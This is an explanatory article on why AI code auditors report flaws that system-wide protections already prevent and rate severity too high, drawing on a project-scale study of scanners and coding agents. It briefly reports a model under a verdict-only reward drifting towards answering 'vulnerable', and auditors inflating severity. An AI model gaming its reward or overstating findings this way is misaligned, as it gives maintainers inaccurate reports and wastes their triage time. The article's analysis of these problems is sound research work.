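# Why AI code auditors miss system-wide protections and overrate severity

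## Invariants, security findings and severity ratings

An AI code auditor is a language model that reads a program's source code and reports security flaws. It may answer a single prompt or run as an agent with tools for searching a project, opening files and executing code. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes such auditors finding critical flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software. The auditors also make two recurring errors. They report flaws that a protection elsewhere in the system already prevents, and they rate real flaws as more serious than the software's maintainers do.

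Both errors can come out of very little code. Say a web application stores invoices for many companies, and a customer reads one by opening an address that ends in the invoice's number. A request handler, the function that answers visits to that address, does the work:

```
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = database.find(Invoice, invoice_id)
    return page(invoice)
```

This code doesn't check who owns the invoice. An AI auditor that reads only these lines will report that any customer can read a competitor's invoices by typing in another number, and it will likely call the leak critical. That report is a finding, a claim that a particular piece of code is vulnerable. The claim is sensible. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, uses a very similar invoice handler to explain the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw in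 which an application gives an object to anyone who supplies its identifier.

But suppose a layer underneath restricts every query to the caller's own account. The PostgreSQL database offers such a layer. Its manual page *Row Security Policies* describes how policies on a table limit which rows each user's normal queries can return. With a suitable policy on the invoice table, looking up a competitor's invoice returns no rows. The finding is then a false positive, meaning it describes no real vulnerability.

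The handler doesn't show whether the layer actually protects the invoices. PostgreSQL tables have no policies until somebody adds them. VMware's guide to the same feature warns that a table's owner is typically exempt, so an application that logs in to the database as the owner could have a correct policy and no protection. An auditor that stopped reading as soon as it saw the policy would make the opposite mistake and assume the invoices were protected.

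Maintainers usually rate the severity of real flaws on a scale such as low, medium, high and critical, based on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm follows. Many start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings of a flaw's properties into a score from 0 to 10. If the database layer separates companies but not the employees within a company, the invoice handler has a real flaw because a warehouse worker can read invoices meant for the accounts department. A "critical" rating is still probably too high, because no one outside the company can read them.

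### Cross-cutting invariants

Google's book chapter on designing understandable systems defines a system invariant as a property that stays true whatever the system's environment does, even if users are malicious. For example, "customers see only their own account's invoices" is an invariant. An invariant is cross-cutting when code, configuration or convention outside the function under review makes it hold throughout the system. The guard is the code or setting that enforces the invariant, which in the invoice example is the row policy.

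*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures a wall around every protected object, with a guarded door. Its principle of complete mediation requires an authority check on every access to every object. The paper notes that this forces a system-wide view of access control, which an auditor looking at only one function does not have.

| Kind of invariant | Where the protection sits | A false alarm it can cause |
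|---|---|---|
| Framework default | In a library, active unless a developer turns it off | "This page prints raw user text", when the template library encodes all text |
| Check before every handler | In middleware (code that runs ahead of each handler), a routing file or a parent class | "Anyone can open this admin page" |
| Ownership of memory by the caller | In every function that calls this one | "This buffer may be too small", when every caller allocates enough |
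| Type guarantee | In the definition of a data type | "This query accepts hostile text", when the type admits only checked text |
| Build setting | In the options that decide what goes into the released program | "This debug page leaks passwords", when the page never ships |
| Documented convention | In a manual or a comment | "Two threads can corrupt this object", when the manual forbids sharing it |

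Semgrep gives examples of access checks written entirely outside the code they protect. One web application wraps its pages in a login check inside the file that lists its URLs. Another puts the login and administrator checks in a parent class, so the page's own code contains neither.

A protection that depends on callers is harder to verify, because every caller has to uphold it. According to Google's chapter, a reviewer of any component that relies on preconditions must understand every place in the system that calls it. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a caller failure in Linux. A function in a driver for sharing USB devices releases a lock on whatever structure it receives, which looks correct when read alone. But when devices are attached and detached in certain sequences, error-handling code passes the function a structure that does not exist,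 and the kernel crashes.

Documented conventions are the exception because no code enforces them. The property holds only as long as people follow them, and an auditor could read every line of the program without learning that the rule exists.

The word "cross-cutting" goes back to aspect-oriented programming, an approach to organising code that Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues introduced in *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (1997). When programmers divide a system into functional units, some properties do not fit inside any one unit. Kiczales and colleagues called these properties aspects, though programmers now more often call them cross-cutting concerns. Their main example was efficiency. An image-processing program took 768 lines when written cleanly and 35,213 with hand-made optimisations running across its parts. Failure handling was another example, since adding it to a prototype means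 making small changes all over the code. They proposed writing each aspect separately and using a tool, the weaver, to merge it into the rest.

Modern frameworks do something similar for security. Google's chapter recommends moving authentication, authorization and logging out of individual services and into a shared framework, where application developers cannot forget them and a reviewer can check them without reading each service. This is good engineering, but the more a project centralises its guards, the more of its functions look unprotected when read alone.

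### Following a value through the code

Security tools describe many flaws as a path through the program from a source to a sink. The source is where a value under an attacker's control enters, such as the invoice number in the address. The sink is the operation where that value can do damage, here the database lookup. A sanitizer is a step between them that makes the value harmless, for example by rejecting everything but digits. A tool can follow the call graph, a map of which functions call which, from source to sink.

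Those terms are nearly enough for SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an input field, because a sound sanitizer on every route prevents the attack. But in the invoice case, 4711 is a valid invoice number, and sanitizing it doesn't change whose invoice it is. The application has to check permission, and Semgrep (2026) stresses that the check must concern the same object that reaches the sink. In one of its examples, an application checks that the user may access a parent record, then deletes a child record identified by a separate number. The child record could belong to someone else, and the check on the route doesn't cover it.

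The call graph can also omit protections. A framework often runs its checks automatically, with no visible call from the handler, and the database enforces row policies outside the program's call graph.

### One path and every path

An auditor can prove that code is vulnerable by finding one feasible path, which means a single input that a real attacker could send and that leads through the real system to a harmful result. Proving that a guard holds requires ruling out every path around it. Luo and colleagues describe bugs as the overlap between the set of executions that an attacker's inputs can produce and the set that reach an error state. Any execution in that overlap proves a flaw, so the code is safe only if the overlap is empty.

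Computer scientists have known about this asymmetry for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that no threat went unanticipated. Bruni and Gori (2024), in the lecture slides *Program analysis*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1976 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs well but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that a function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them. The slides also cite Peter O'Hearn, who developed a logic for proving that programs are faulty. He observed that someone looking for bugs must remember information along a path but may forget some of the paths, while someone proving correctness may forget information along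 a path but must remember every path.

One path is enough to prove a bug only if the path is feasible, meaning that the program can actually execute it. An auditor that reads only the invoice handler may report a path that the database layer later blocks. In program analysis terms, the auditor has over-approximated, which means that it counted executions that cannot happen. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* describes the usual trade-off, in which over-approximation risks false positives but misses no bugs, and under-approximation does the reverse. An AI auditor has neither guarantee because, as Luo and colleagues observe, it follows a few plausible paths. It can therefore miss real executions and include impossible ones in the same audit.

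Refuting a claim therefore takes more work than making it. The invoice claim was based on three lines of code. Refuting it requires checking that the policy covers the invoice table, that the application does not connect as the table's owner, and that each request sets the right account before the query runs. Establishing the invariant for the whole application takes even more work, since a nightly export might use a different connection. Full mathematical proof is rarely practical. Google's chapter cites a proof for one microkernel, the small core of an operating system, that took about 20 person-years.

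Severity ratings are plausibly biased in the same direction. An auditor can support a "critical" rating by describing one disastrous attack, but to support "low" it has to argue that no attacker can do anything worse, which is another claim about every path.

Telling auditors to assume that guards work would not solve the problem, because they could then miss flaws in the guards themselves. Luo and colleagues examine one such flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library. A guard compares the format of the incoming pixels with the colour space, which appears to ensure that both have the same number of channels. But one branch of the guard accepts a wildcard format without comparing anything. A crafted file can then declare 13 channels and make the program read past the end of a four-byte buffer. An agent that checks only the guard's ordinary paths wrongly concludes that the code is secure.

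*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) calls this kind of mistake the premature discharge of safety obligations, and treats it as the core reliability failure of detection by language models. Its system pairs each guard with the operation it protects and passes the pairs to a proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) found in tests on Android kernel drivers that letting a language model make the final decision on warnings often removed more false alarms, but also removed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

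### Precision, recall and the base rate

A true positive is a finding that describes a real vulnerability. Precision is the share of findings that are true positives, and the false discovery rate is one minus precision. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the auditor finds. The false-positive rate is the share of safe pieces of code that the auditor wrongly flags.

People often confuse precision, recall, false discovery rate and false positive rate. In Semgrep's 2025 study, the coding agent Claude Code returned 59 IDOR findings, of which 13 were real, giving a precision of 22% and a false discovery rate of 78%. Semgrep labelled the 22% a "true positive rate", which normally means recall. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) also reports an "86% false positive rate" that is actually a false discovery rate. Calculating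 a false positive rate requires a count of the safe code that the auditor correctly left unflagged, which a list of findings doesn't include.

An auditor can also be mostly right in what it reports and still miss most of the flaws. In 2026, Semgrep, a vendor testing its own product against rivals, compared results on 275 hand-reviewed code locations. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 80.1% precision but only 13.9% recall, while Semgrep's product reached 57.5% precision and 59.9% recall.

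Precision depends heavily on how rare flaws are. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of code pieces that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Among *N* pieces of code, *bN* are vulnerable and the auditor flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are safe, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true findings by all findings cancels *N*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

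If 1% of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, an auditor that catches 90% of the vulnerable ones and clears 90% of the safe ones will report 90 real flaws and 990 false ones. Its precision is 8.3%, so about 92% of its findings are false alarms. Expecting most alarms to be real because a detector is "90% accurate" is called the base-rate fallacy. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture on spotting attacks in network traffic, uses the same rates and also arrives at 92%.

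Better recall would barely improve precision. An auditor that caught all 100 flaws would still have a precision of only 9.2%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise precision to about 48%. Axelsson similarly concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detectors. Test sets can hide this problem when they contain too many vulnerable samples. Li and colleagues point out that a model that flags everything scores 50% precision and 100% recall on a set where half the samples are vulnerable. Its precision would be 1% on the 10,000 functions above.

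A working cross-cutting guard lowers the base rate further. If the row policy protects 300 handlers like the invoice one, none of them has the leak, so every finding of that leak is false, however good the auditor's recall is elsewhere. The false alarms are also correlated, because an auditor that overlooks the policy once can repeat the mistake for all 300 handlers. This can quickly cause alarm fatigue in the people who read the reports.

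## Four explanations of the two errors

People who study or receive false alarms like those about the 300 invoice handlers disagree about what causes them. Some think the auditor never saw the row policy, and others think it saw the policy but reasoned badly. Others think nobody could have settled the question by reading code, or that newer auditors test their claims and have mostly stopped making the mistake. All four explanations can be right about different findings, and some researchers supply evidence for more than one, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

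### Missing context

For years, most academic work on machine-learned detectors tested whether they could tell if a single function, viewed alone, contained a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found this framing in 88% of 81 papers from leading venues, and they argue that the function alone usually doesn't provide enough information to decide. One of their examples is a function that splits an array into equal pieces. If a caller asks for zero pieces, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. Every caller may reject zero first, but the function's code doesn't show whether they do. Risse and colleagues concluded that more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets need such outside context, including functions labelled safe, many of which would be dangerous if called differently.

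On this view, a false alarm is a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. Researchers who build conventional analysis tools already separate manifest bugs, which occur whatever the caller does, from latent bugs, which occur only with particular callers. The system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports "potential" vulnerabilities, each with the condition that would make it real, such as a caller passing a pointer to unallocated memory.

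A more ambitious remedy is to have the auditor search for the caller. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that queries a map of the program for callers, callees (the functions that a function calls) and data flows. To show the need for this, they had a language model assess 138 functions with known flaws, and it classified 99 as requiring evidence from outside the function. In 60% of those cases the evidence was in a callee, and in 19% it was a check made by a caller. The sample included no safe functions, so the results measure what an auditor needs to confirm a flaw, which may differ from what it needs to dismiss a false alarm. *Antaeus* (2026), which describes a system for finding logic flaws across whole projects, gives an example of an operation that the model could assess only with information about how the surrounding application used that operation.

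Giving a model more code doesn't always help, though. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues found that adding raw callers, callees and global variables lowered the accuracy of two older code models. They conclude that a system has to select the relevant code and train the model to reason about it.

If missing context is the main cause, false alarms should cluster where the guard is far from the flagged code and disappear when the auditor retrieves the guard. Severity ratings should improve too, because the surrounding code often shows who can reach a flaw. In the invoice example, the auditor reported a leak because it never opened the file that creates the row policy, and it would have dropped the finding if it had.

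### Faulty judgement

The auditor may open that file and still report the leak, because a lookup by number with no ownership check looks like a textbook IDOR. People who blame judgement for the errors expect this to happen often.

Their early evidence comes from guards in plain view. *To Err is Machine* (2024) reports a manual review of 300 responses in which 14 models had called code vulnerable. Of these, 159 explained a bounds check (a test that an index fits its buffer) or a null check (a test that a pointer points to something), and half of those explanations were wrong. The models are now old, so the rate is out of date, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) still cites Steenhoek and colleagues for the diagnosis that models fail to reason about how such checks relate to the operations they protect.

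A model may instead be relying on surface features of vulnerable code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the word counts of each function, and it scored about as well as leading detectors. They use this result to criticise the benchmarks, but it also shows that a detector can score well on surface features alone. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model must explain the flaw in a vulnerable function and clear the patched version. It reports that even the reasoning models Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did both in fewer than 30% of pairs. Many patches add a missing guard, so a model that flags both versions has probably overlooked the guard, although a model can also fail a pair by missing the original flaw.

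The request itself may push the model towards reporting a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could judge if short programs met their written requirements, using programming exercises rather than security audits. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied security, keeping the code fixed while varying the wording of the task, for example from verifying that code meets security standards to identifying threats. The wording changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling flawed code from safe code.

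Training can create the same tendency. *Graph Is the Verifier* reports that a model rewarded only for its verdict drifted towards answering "vulnerable", and labelled both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs. The figure was 19.0% when the reward also covered the evidence the model cited and the type of flaw it named. The paper explains that a verdict-only reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as an investigation.

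*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* takes this position furthest, holding that stronger models and more context bring "more fluent justifications, not more discharged obligations". In its experiments, however, agents with access to the whole project mostly erred towards calling code safe. That supports the claim that models settle questions too early, but it doesn't explain why they would settle on "vulnerable". Some toolmakers are nonetheless sure that models err towards "vulnerable". In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) reproduce a review prompt from their scanning pipeline, which warns that models are "biased toward seeing bugs and over-rating severity".

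If this explanation is right, many false alarms will remain even when the auditor is shown the guard, and rewording the request will change the number of findings without improving their precision. The remedy is then to rely less on the auditor's own judgment, for instance by having a proof checker give the final verdict or by training models to cite evidence that software can check.

### Missing policy

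Even an auditor that read every line and never reasoned badly would misclassify some bugs, because code doesn't show which attackers a project defends against. Many maintainers complain of such misclassification. According to the Linux kernel's *security bugs* guide, most bugs reported to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that reporters misclassified because they didn't know the kernel's threat model. A proposed change to the kernel's *Documentation* would tell reporters to consider whether an issue crosses a trust boundary, a line between parties with different privileges. For example, if only an administrator can trigger a crash, the attacker may gain nothing, since an administrator can usually switch the machine off anyway.

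The guide's complaint applies to human reporters as well as AI. In another patch to the kernel's *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) writes that many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, also writes from experience as a maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, that AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

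Code also leaves out how an application is deployed. Galea Curmi and Wilde caution that their own severity labels may be too high, because a model cannot detect a login system in front of the application, a firewall, a network rule or a rate limit. An operator may have set these up without leaving a trace in the project's files.

The missing-context explanation partly applies to threat models, because some are written down, including the kernel developers', and an auditor can retrieve them. But a document helps only if it covers the case at hand, and developers may not decide what their project promises until they have to respond to a report. In the invoice example, the auditor may correctly work out that a warehouse worker can read the accounts department's invoices, but only the company can say whether it meant to prevent that.

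If the errors come from missing policy, two projects could classify the same defect differently and both be right. Better models and more source code would help little, but a published threat model would help immediately. Severity errors should also outlast false alarms, because severity depends on the deployment even when everyone agrees the flaw is real.

### A passing stage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the optimistic case in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It says that progress in software security used to be limited by how hard it was to find flaws, and is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" what AI finds.

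Much of the evidence for the other explanations comes from models that answered once about code someone else had selected. A current agent can search the project, build the program, write an attack and run it. Running the attack compensates for both missing context and faulty judgement, because a working guard makes the attack fail whether or not the agent found or understood the guard. An agent auditing the invoice application would log in as a customer of another company, request invoice 4711, receive nothing and discard the finding before any maintainer saw it.

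Some outside evidence supports this explanation. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two general coding agents, and the one that investigated each warning more had a smaller share of false alarms. The two ran on different models, so effort may not fully explain the difference. Despite his complaint about security context, Stenberg agrees that reports to curl have become much better and that worthless ones are now rare.

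Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. In its disclosure programme, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces each finding and reassesses its severity before the maintainers receive it. Reviewers confirmed most of the serious findings they checked but lowered the severity of many, so the case for this account is stronger for false alarms than for inflated ratings.

On this view, precision should keep rising with each generation of models and with the effort spent on each finding, while the backlog of real flaws grows. Anthropic reports that some maintainers have already asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

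### Where the explanations part

The explanations disagree most clearly about whether added context helps. If the errors come from missing context, adding well-chosen context should help, but if they come from poor judgement, it often won't. Existing experiments on this question can be misleading. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on functions shown alone, with their callers or with their callees. Wherever the added context made a statistically significant difference, the models found fewer flaws. But every function in the test was vulnerable, so the study could measure missed flaws but not false alarms. If context made a model more likely to call code safe, the model would do worse on this test but might raise fewer false alarms in practice.

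People divide differently over how much running an attack proves. An earlier edition of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide treats an issue nobody can reproduce as not exploitable, and therefore not a security bug. This makes reproduction necessary, and the optimists rely on it heavily. Maintainers who stress policy reply that a perfectly reproducible crash can still be an ordinary bug. Galea Curmi and Wilde agree with them on this point. They rank a working attack on a local copy below confirmation by a maintainer or a published vulnerability record, and say that it cannot replace a maintainer's triage. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since the agent may have tried the wrong path.

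It is also unclear whether auditors have a single correct severity rating to calibrate against. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) assumes they do, at least in part. CVSS defines each property formally, and a model breaks the definitions when it reads "could lead to" as "did lead to", or treats missing information as the worst case. Better reasoning could correct these mistakes of judgement. Yet the two published ratings disagreed on three of the four reports the paper examined closely. If the right rating depends on the deployment, an auditor can learn to match one project's ratings and still be wrong for the next project, and "inflation" only means that the auditor rates severity higher than a particular assessor does.

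Finally, they differ on whether a false alarm is worse than a missed flaw. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* emphasises missed flaws, because an attacker needs only one. Filtering out false alarms can also discard valid reports. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the models rejected 1,350 reports on a second look. Later review found that 777 of these described real defects, although the models had usually kept another report of the same defect. The proposed kernel *Documentation* says the security team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability", but also that ordinary bugs sent to its list use up triage capacity that other reports need. Stenberg estimates that the work takes hours to days per issue. When reviewers run out of time, a false alarm can itself lead to a missed flaw, because the real report is still unread.

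## What project-wide scans overlook

One way to choose between the four explanations is to run auditors on whole projects and find the cause of each false alarm. Li and colleagues did this in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. The January 2026 version covered seven tools and 385 manually checked warnings. A later revision added general coding agents and sorted 5,896 false positives by cause.

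The tools erred for several reasons, most often because they misjudged what a function or variable does. The general agents, which could open any file in a project, overlooked guards about as often as they stopped reading too early.

### Tools, projects and warnings

The revised study compares eleven tools. Four are conventional static analysers, including GitHub's CodeQL and Semgrep's scanner, which search code for human-written patterns without using a language model. Five are research systems that give a language model a fixed role in a larger procedure. The last two are general agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both companies have since released stronger models.

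The two most relevant research systems are IRIS and RepoAudit. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) introduced IRIS in *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*. It uses a language model to identify which functions in a project could be sources or sinks for a given kind of flaw. CodeQL then searches for paths between them, and the model reviews each path to filter out false alarms. In RepoAudit, the model starts at a source and follows function calls outward, by default for three layers. Going deeper makes the prompts and their cost grow exponentially.

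Li and colleagues ran two tests. The first measured recall on 265 known flaws, and the general agents scored highest. The second measured how many warnings were false in 24 live projects or parts of projects, including several Linux subsystems, the text editor Vim and the login server Keycloak. For 21 of the 24, the scanned version was newer than the reported August 2025 knowledge cutoffs of the agents' models. Much of the code in those versions may predate the cutoffs, so the models could still have seen it in training.

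Nobody knew in advance which flaws the live projects contained, so each warning needed its own judgment. For the January edition, two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 385 warnings, over 20 minutes each, and found 363 of them false. At that pace, the 6,442 warnings sampled for the revision would have taken more than 2,500 hours, so Codex helped label them and people checked part of its work. This larger sample contained 5,896 false warnings, a false discovery rate of about 92%.

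That rate mostly describes the noisier tools, and it covers only eight classes of flaw. Four concern memory and other resources: leaks, use of memory after it is freed, null pointers, and files or connections left open. In the other four, hostile input reaches a file path, a system command, a web page or executable code. None of the eight is a missing permission check, so the invoice handler's IDOR would have been out of scope. The guards in this study are mainly null checks, cleanup code and sanitizers. Permission checks may well be harder for auditors because frameworks so often keep them in another file, but these results don't show whether they are.

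### What went wrong in each warning

Two of the researchers read through the false positives, drew up categories of causes, and revised the categories until they agreed. Three of the resulting causes directly involve missed protections.

The first is context cut off between functions. In ActiveMQ, a message broker written in Java, IRIS flagged a line that creates an object from a parameter because an attacker might control the parameter. The value comes from a function called `setAdmin`, and every call to `setAdmin` passes fixed text such as "admins". IRIS started its trace inside `setAdmin` and worked forward, so it never looked at the callers. Li and colleagues write that the general agents also typically pick a likely source and trace forward from it. This method is poorly suited to finding cross-cutting guards because it skips any protection upstream of the starting point.

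(The ActiveMQ verdict does lean on an assumption about policy. Somebody who installs the broker could pass other values to `setAdmin`, so the warning is false only if the project trusts the people who configure it. It probably does.)

The second cause is that a tool misclassifies a program point, meaning it is wrong about what a piece of code is or does. One language model read a variable named `new` in a Linux sound driver as a pointer to freshly allocated memory, as in C++, and warned that it could be null. The variable holds a single byte and cannot be null. Semgrep's scanner, which uses no language model, made nearly the same mistake in Vim when it mistook an integer named `delete` for the C++ instruction that releases memory. IRIS labelled Java's `Map.put`, which stores an entry in a lookup table, as a dangerous operation. Java programs call it very often, so that one label produced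 many false alarms.

RepoAudit also missed guards that it had in view. In a small Linux driver, it warned that a request could be null when a later function used it, although a check in between returns an error if the request is null. All three functions involved are short, simple and in the same file, so missing context doesn't explain the mistake. It is a clear example of the faulty judgement described in the previous section.

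The remaining causes vary. A model analysing Vim concluded that a single run of the program would call two functions with the same name, one after the other, although one is for Windows, the other is for the Haiku operating system, and no build of Vim contains both. Another tool reported an unclosed database query inside a Java construct that closes it automatically. IRIS examined a database query when asked only about attacks on file paths. Its answer correctly stated that the question didn't apply, but still called the code vulnerable.

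A warning can have several of these faults, but the study counts only one primary cause per warning. In the revision, the labellers considered the causes in a fixed order: misclassified program points, errors in following the program's flow, misread semantics such as a missed guard, and failure to follow the prompt. So if a tool both mistook a function for a dangerous one and missed the check in front of it, the error counts as a misclassification. The share for missed guards is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out any that occurred alongside a fault earlier in the order.

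The pooled shares also need correcting because IRIS running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced 1,870 of the 5,896 false positives (32%). A cause that explained all of this configuration's errors and no others would appear to account for about a third of all false positives. The table leaves this configuration out and shows the remaining results alongside those for the two general agents and the January edition.

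| Primary cause | All tools but IRIS with GPT-4 (4,026 false positives) | Codex and Claude Code (112) | January edition, all tools (363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified program point | 52.0% | 41.1% | 19.0% |
| Context cut off between functions | 19.0% | 17.9% | 37.5% |
| Missed guard | 11.5% | 19.6% | 12.7% |
| Other | 17.5% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Misclassification and missing context swapped places between the editions. Both the tools and the sampling had changed. In January no tool could contribute more than ten warnings per project, which kept the noisiest tools from dominating the sample. The fixed order may also have mattered, since it moves any doubtful case from the second row of the table to the first. The share of false alarms attributed to missing context, whether a fifth or two fifths, depends heavily on who is counting and how.

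The agents' column is more relevant to current auditors, but it covers 112 cases, under 2% of the full pool. Missed guards account for 22 of them and cut-off context for 20. Even if the cases were independent, the true share of missed guards could be anywhere from about 13% to 28%, and they aren't fully independent, because one misunderstanding can produce several warnings in the same project. These cases are too few to show that agents miss guards more often than other tools do. But if missing context caused nearly all of these two kinds of error, an agent that can open any file should make few of them, and together they still make up over a third of the agents' cases.

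The largest row, at 52%, is harder to assign to one explanation. Mistaking a variable called `new` for a pointer is bad judgement, but missing the fact that a project's own function always returns a valid pointer is closer to missing context, or even missing policy if the rule is only a convention. Some of the 52% must therefore be missed invariants that were classified as something else.

### A leak that the caller cleans up

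One of the false alarms concerns zsmalloc, a memory allocator in the Linux kernel. When the kernel sets up a memory pool, a function called `create_cache` makes two caches for it, one after the other. Simplified, the function in the Linux kernel source does this:

```
create_cache(pool):
    pool.handles = make_cache("handles")
    if that failed: return error

    name = make_name("pages")
    if that failed: return error      # handles still allocated

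    pool.pages = make_cache(name)
    if that failed:
        release(pool.handles)         # handles released
        pool.handles = nothing
        return error
```

The second exit looks like a memory leak because the function gives up there without releasing the first cache, which it has already made. The warning is more persuasive because the same function does release that cache at its last exit, a few lines down. A reviewer would suspect that somebody remembered the cleanup in one place and forgot it in the other. The code's history adds to the suspicion. A 2024 Linux kernel patch added the early exit when it gave every pool's caches their own names, which introduced a new step that could fail.

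There is no leak because, as Li and colleagues explain, the caller does the cleanup. When `create_cache` returns an error, the code that requested the pool tears down the whole pool, which releases both caches. The cleanup at the last exit is redundant but harmless, because it also clears the pointer, which keeps the teardown from releasing anything twice.

This is an example of the "ownership of memory by the caller" row in the first section's table, and it shows why such invariants are awkward to check. To clear the warning, an auditor has to leave the function, find the caller, see that it handles the error by destroying the pool, and follow that into a third function to check that the first cache is on the list. The code inside `create_cache` gives no reason to do any of this and makes the warning look correct.

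Comparing similar pieces of code is still a sensible way to look for bugs, and static analysers do it by design. GitHub's *Inconsistent nullness check*, a CodeQL rule, flags a call whose result isn't checked for null when the results of most other calls to the same function are. Its documentation warns that the flagged calls won't necessarily cause errors when the program runs. An inconsistency is a reason to investigate further, and the zsmalloc warning resulted from skipping that step.

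### The convention behind 4,827 warnings

The largest cluster of false alarms in the study came from CodeQL, not from a language model. In the January edition, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia toolkit written in C, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. Certain functions in gpac return pointers that are never null when the functions are used according to the project's conventions, so their callers don't check for null. CodeQL flagged these callers because it has a general rule that treats unchecked pointers as suspect.

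For example, a gpac function fetches a list item by its position and returns null if the position is past the end. The calling code first reads the list's length and then loops only over positions within it, so this caller can never trigger the null branch. CodeQL detected the branch but didn't connect it with the loop.

CodeQL issued 6,774 warnings across all nine C and C++ projects, and 71% of them came from a single convention in one project. That is sixteen times as many as the 300 invoice handlers in the first section, which were invented to show how one overlooked guard can produce many warnings.

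Du and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, note that static analysis tools often have high false-positive rates on large systems. CodeQL, one such tool, applied its rule literally and could not learn the convention. A language model might infer the convention from the surrounding code, and RepoAudit apparently did, because Li and colleagues report that it interpreted these calls correctly and did not flag them. But RepoAudit issued 77 other warnings about gpac, and all ten that the researchers checked were false.

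The researchers sampled ten of CodeQL's gpac warnings, and four described real defects. A developer who turned the rule off because it produced so many warnings would also have silenced the valid ones.

### Codex and Claude Code

The general agents issued far fewer warnings than the older tools. Codex issued 44 across all 24 projects, fewer than two per project, while RepoAudit had issued over 1,500 on nine of them in the January edition. Claude Code issued more warnings than Codex. The two agents had 112 false positives between them, so at least 68 came from Claude Code, even if all 44 Codex warnings were false.

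Codex also had the lower false discovery rate, and it made more tool calls, such as searches and file reads, per warning. This comparison, mentioned in the previous section, is weaker support than it seems for the optimists, who expect false alarms to fall as agents put more work into each finding. An agent can also make more calls per warning simply because it is more selective about what it reports. If two agents each make 3,000 tool calls, and one reports 50 flaws while the other reports 150, the first has made 60 calls per warning and the second 20. The agents also ran on different models from different companies, and the researchers ran each configuration once.

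Codex also helped to label the warnings, including its own. If it misreads a guard when auditing, it could make the same mistake when grading and count its own false alarm as a real flaw. The other tools' warnings don't get this advantage. Human checks of 355 warnings reduce the problem, and Li and colleagues report that Codex's labels were highly accurate on the sample they validated. Their sampling rule implies that the human checks covered all 44 of Codex's own warnings, though they never say so. If so, self-grading can't have lowered Codex's false discovery rate by much.

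Whoever did the grading, 44 warnings are too few to give a precise rate. Reclassifying a single warning moves the rate by more than two percentage points, and chance alone could shift it by up to 15 points in either direction. The ranking of the two agents could still hold, but the exact gap between them is unreliable.

The study contains better evidence that the way an agent works matters. Some of the specialised systems did worse than the general agents even with the same underlying model. RepoAudit, for instance, uses the model mainly to describe paths through the code, and then fixed logic decides whether a path is a flaw. If the model describes a path wrongly, no later step can catch the error. A general agent can go back and read the file again, but the 22 missed guards suggest that it often doesn't when it needs to check for a guard.

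### Supplying the missing specifications

A scanner that lacks information about what a project's functions do misses flaws as well as raising false alarms. In one of the known flaws, a Linux driver allocates a network buffer with the kernel's own function, `dev_alloc_skb`, then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL's built-in rules look for standard allocation functions such as `malloc`, so it didn't treat the buffer as something that had to be released. In the January edition, CodeQL, Semgrep's scanner and a research system called KNighter each missed all 64 of the known C and C++ flaws. The researchers traced 62 of CodeQL's misses, and all of the other two tools', to this kind of missing information about functions.

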